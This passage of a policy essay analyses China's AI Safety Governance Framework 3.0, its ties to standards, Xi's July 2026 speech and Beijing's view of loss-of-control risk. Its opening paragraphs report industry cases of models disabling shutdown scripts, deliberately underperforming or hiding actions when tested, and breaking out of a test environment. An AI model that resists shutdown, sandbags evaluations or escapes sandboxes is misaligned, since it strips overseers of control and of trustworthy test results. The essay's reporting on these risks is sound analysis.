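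In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", TC260 cites industry reports as evidence. Some models told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores, a description that fits the Hugging Face incident.

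The box is more specific than anything on the subject in version 1.0, but it omits the models' names, how often they behaved this way, and under what conditions. Those details matter because a model that resists shutdown once in a contrived test is a different problem from one that does so regularly in ordinary use.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same, possibly faster each time. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. The summary printed with Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) softens the claim about the trend to "may show", but in the Chinese text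 the trend has already appeared and only its outcome is uncertain. TC260 gives no example of the trend and does not set a level of self-improvement at which a developer should stop.

Testing is an important part of the response. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment: companies evaluate themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre acknowledged in the same report that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. Even with that testing, all three layers would be vulnerable to a model that can detect when it is being tested.

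## How much weight do the week's AI releases carry?

The Framework imposes no legal duties, but it may still influence how officials treat a company. Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar, told CCTV News that regulators can assess businesses against it, so businesses should assess themselves first. Wen added that customers may trust a company more if it follows the recommendations voluntarily.

This is a reasonable prediction, since CAC guided the drafting and supervises AI companies, but Wen's answer included no example of a regulator doing it. To serve as a ruler, the Framework also needs important details that TC260 has left to others, such as the boundaries between risk grades. The Framework's weight depends largely on whether its recommendations end up in binding laws, rules or standards.

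### From recommendations to rules

Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster. Their best evidence is a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that TC260 released in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, to map the standards needed to implement that version. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, had taken effect.

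This and TC260's call for drafters of a risk-grading standard, ten days after 2.0, are the clearest links on record between the Framework and binding rules. But the map covered current standards as well as future ones, so a standard's place on it doesn't prove that it was written because of the Framework.

Industry bodies may provide another route. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that they could publish case studies, share news of incidents and bring AI users and security companies together to write group standards. Some of these might later become industry or national standards. Tang was describing what could happen after 3.0 and did not report any results.

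The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law has no documented link to the Framework. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the law's first explicit reference to AI, according to Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog. Legislators adopted it six weeks after the release of version 2.0. Both texts combine support for AI with control of its risks, but this proves little because the combination is standard in Chinese policy. A July 2026 Xinhua commentary on China's measures against AI risks listed the amended law, the rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics, but not the Framework.

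TC260's new working group on AI security, WG9, is better placed to turn recommendations into requirements. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the committee set it up in Zhuhai between 31 March and 3 April. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it, and its 89 member organisations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. They will survey existing work, propose a structure for AI security standards and then write the standards. At the first meeting, members discussed eight new proposals and five standards under development. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) counts 16 proposed national standards at the second meeting, in Shanghai in May. TC260 is responsible for both WG9 and the Framework, though SESEC doesn't describe the group as a means of carrying out the Framework.

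The most important of WG9's projects is a mandatory standard on AI agents. The plan appears in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which is dated 27 June, although trade publications reported it in late July. The notice puts CAC in charge and gives the drafters 18 months, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC.

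CAC had proposed the agent standard by the time of the Zhuhai meeting, more than five months before Framework 3.0, so the standard can't have originated in 3.0's new agent section. Version 2.0 might have contributed, since CNCERT/CC organised the work on that version and is now helping to write the standard. But the notice doesn't mention any version of the Framework, and officials worried about the same technology could easily arrive at similar measures independently.

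According to SESEC, the proposal would apply to agents that run on phones, computers, wearables or the cloud and can use tools. It covers their identity and permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. Some participants in Zhuhai objected to making it mandatory, arguing that nobody had clearly defined an agent, that the technology was immature and that early rules could hold back innovation. The plan still went ahead as a mandatory standard.

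WG9 is also working on a mandatory standard for AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. CAC published draft rules on these services in December 2025 and final, binding rules in April 2026, and WG9 is revising its standard to match them. The Framework may have influenced the rules, since Version 2.0 had warned about emotional dependence on human-like AI, but the standard is based directly on the CAC regulation.

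A general AI law would matter more than any of these standards. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The trade weekly from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心 reported that on 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on such a law. Drafters of such a law may borrow from the Framework, but neither the plan nor the promise came from TC260 or Cybersecurity Week.

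### The Framework and Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*. In the second of his four points, he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". TC260 repeats this passage word for word at the end of 3.0's fifth principle.

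The committee also borrowed Xi's call to coordinate AI strategies, rules and technical standards and to reach a global framework soon, which appears in its fourth principle. The first sentence of the preface comes almost entirely from his introduction. The preface also promises to look for answers to Xi's four "questions of the times": how people should live with thinking machines, how to stay safe when algorithms help to make decisions, how governance can keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit. The "guiding principle" in the official release notice, which Xinhua published, is the title of his second point.

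TC260 had already included a principle on preventing loss of control in version 2.0, ten months before Xi's speech. In 3.0 the same principle opens with a call to prevent agents from behaving uncontrollably, but the speech doesn't mention agents. The eight weeks between the speech and the release were enough time to rewrite a preface and some principles, but probably not to design the long appendix on agents from scratch.

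Some of Xi's language may even have come from TC260's Framework, rather than the other way round. He warned of "inherent and secondary risks", using the Chinese terms *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生), which TC260 uses for its inherent and derivative classes. Both terms were in the Framework by September 2025, but no one has shown whether his speechwriters took them from there or from wider official usage.

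The week therefore seems to be more a venue for publishing policy than for making it. TC260 contributes technical detail, which is sometimes original, and adjusts its political language to match the leadership's.

### Why release it in September?

TC260 and CAC could have published the week's AI releases elsewhere. The World AI Conference is the main venue for China's AI diplomacy. Xi welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization there and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of responses to the conference by China specialists, that CAC used the occasion to issue an initiative on the global governance of agents.

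The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, is another option. China Daily (2026) reported on its AI security forum in Hong Kong in April, which CAC's chief engineer attended as a guest and CNCERT/CC helped organise. The forum dealt with international cooperation, and the report mentions no new standard or framework. At Standards Weeks, by contrast, specialists discuss drafts line by line, far from the public.

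Jiang and Shi (2026) report in *China promotes human-centered AI governance* that TC260 released its AI ethics guidelines, TC260-005, at yet another event, the China Internet Civilization Conference in Nanning, on 19 May. The guidelines call for human control and emergency response at key stages, advise users to treat AI as a tool instead of a replacement for other people, and encourage developers to share models and tools openly.

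Jiang and Shi emphasise the "common well-being of humanity" in the text. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes guidelines that instead put national interest and social order before individual well-being. SESEC adds that the guidelines create no new rules and are meant to help companies, especially smaller ones, avoid harm and compliance costs. They therefore have no more legal force than the Framework, and TC260 did not need Cybersecurity Week to publish them. It also advised organisations that use agents before September, in guidance that Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026) dates to 1 July.

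Sheehan and Singer see the Framework's release at Cybersecurity Week as a clue to its audience. In 2025, China released version 2.0 at this domestic event and took a separate initiative on AI cooperation to the United Nations the following week. They suggest that the UN would have been the obvious place for the Framework if it had been mainly for foreigners. They conclude that its main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect real policy thinking.

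But foreigners are clearly among the intended readers. TC260 publishes every version in both English and Chinese, and 3.0 promotes the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Its release also came at a useful time for diplomacy, four months after China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, presented 3.0 on 23 September as a clue to Chinese thinking before a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump.

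### Guidance without brakes

In 2025, Geopolitechs argued that the annual updates let CAC stay influential without passing new laws. After its 2023 rules on generative AI, CAC had become more cautious about binding measures. TC260's technical expertise let CAC keep shaping the debate while companies continued building.

Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, made a similar point to CCTV News in favour of 3.0, praising regulatory sandboxes for giving innovators room to make and correct mistakes. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

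Geopolitechs' account of a regulator holding back is now partly out of date. CAC has since issued its rules on human-like AI and started work on the two mandatory standards. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

It still fits the most powerful general-purpose models fairly well. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor, writes that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The new mandatory standards follow that pattern because they cover the agents and companions people use, not the training of more capable models.

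### Is Beijing worried about losing control?

The case that China wants to coordinate on AI risk has become much stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements as evidence, including a speech in which Xi called on China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, a US research institute, wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for a willing partner. Less committed observers have noticed the change too. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes the speech was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Lu points out that leaders used to discuss safety near the end of their remarks, if at all.

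Chinese experts had seen a shift even earlier. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered extreme risks one of the most important additions to 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote him as saying that it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

Arcesati is not convinced that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "control" as foreign safety researchers do. The word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to use a broad definition that included preserving human judgement and power. Lu suggests that Chinese leaders may also want to show concern about safety because it could help China's claim to global leadership now that Chinese models are close to the frontier.

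Other evidence suggests that loss of control is a real concern but not a leading one. An issue of AI Safety in China from before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260's own 90-page report on agents deals mostly with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds only "some concern" in the report about loss of human control. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that most people in Chinese policy and industry are more interested in chip restrictions, model registration and content rules.

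Framework 3.0 addresses part of this scepticism. TC260's examples of models that disable a shutdown script or hide their abilities from testers describe the problem that foreign researchers worry about, and have nothing to do with political control or Chinese-made chips. The proposed agent standard could also make one remedy, emergency shutdown, compulsory.

### Political security and export controls

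Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the emphasis elsewhere. The day before the Jinan ceremony, he published an article on AI in CAC's magazine 中国网信. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) summarises the six risks in order:

1. Threats to political security, as "hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict
2. Faster and cheaper cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples
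3. Espionage and leaks, including through foreign AI products and open-source agents
4. Technological monopoly, including export restrictions and closed AI systems
5. Disruption to social governance, from opaque algorithms to unclear responsibility for automated decisions
6. Changes in warfare, such as the use of AI to identify targets in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran

This list does not include runaway AI, which Wang Lihong of CAC had warned about twelve days earlier and which TC260 made the subject of a principle the day after. Part of the difference comes from Chen's job, since his ministry hunts spies and protects the Party's hold on power. CAC's magazine published his very different account of AI risk in the same week, though that doesn't show that CAC secretly shares his priorities.

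China's binding rules have so far been closer to Chen's first concern. Sheehan and Singer say the main reason for the rules is to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. They don't expect the new attention to catastrophic risks to change that. The agent standard could broaden this focus, because most of its proposed requirements concern a system's actions rather than the content it produces.

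Export controls appear in all three accounts. Chen accuses "certain countries" of using national security as an excuse to restrict technology, and Xi asked other governments not to stretch the concept of national security in AI. In 3.0, TC260 lists the same complaint as a supply chain risk, warning that unilateral restrictions could cut off chips, software, tools and services. This is also a practical danger for Chinese developers, because a company that can't get security updates or spare parts may be unable to keep its systems safe. China has since adopted AI export controls of its own. Concordia AI wrote in a brief of 29 October that these were "not the end of open weight", meaning that Chinese companies could still release models for anyone to download.
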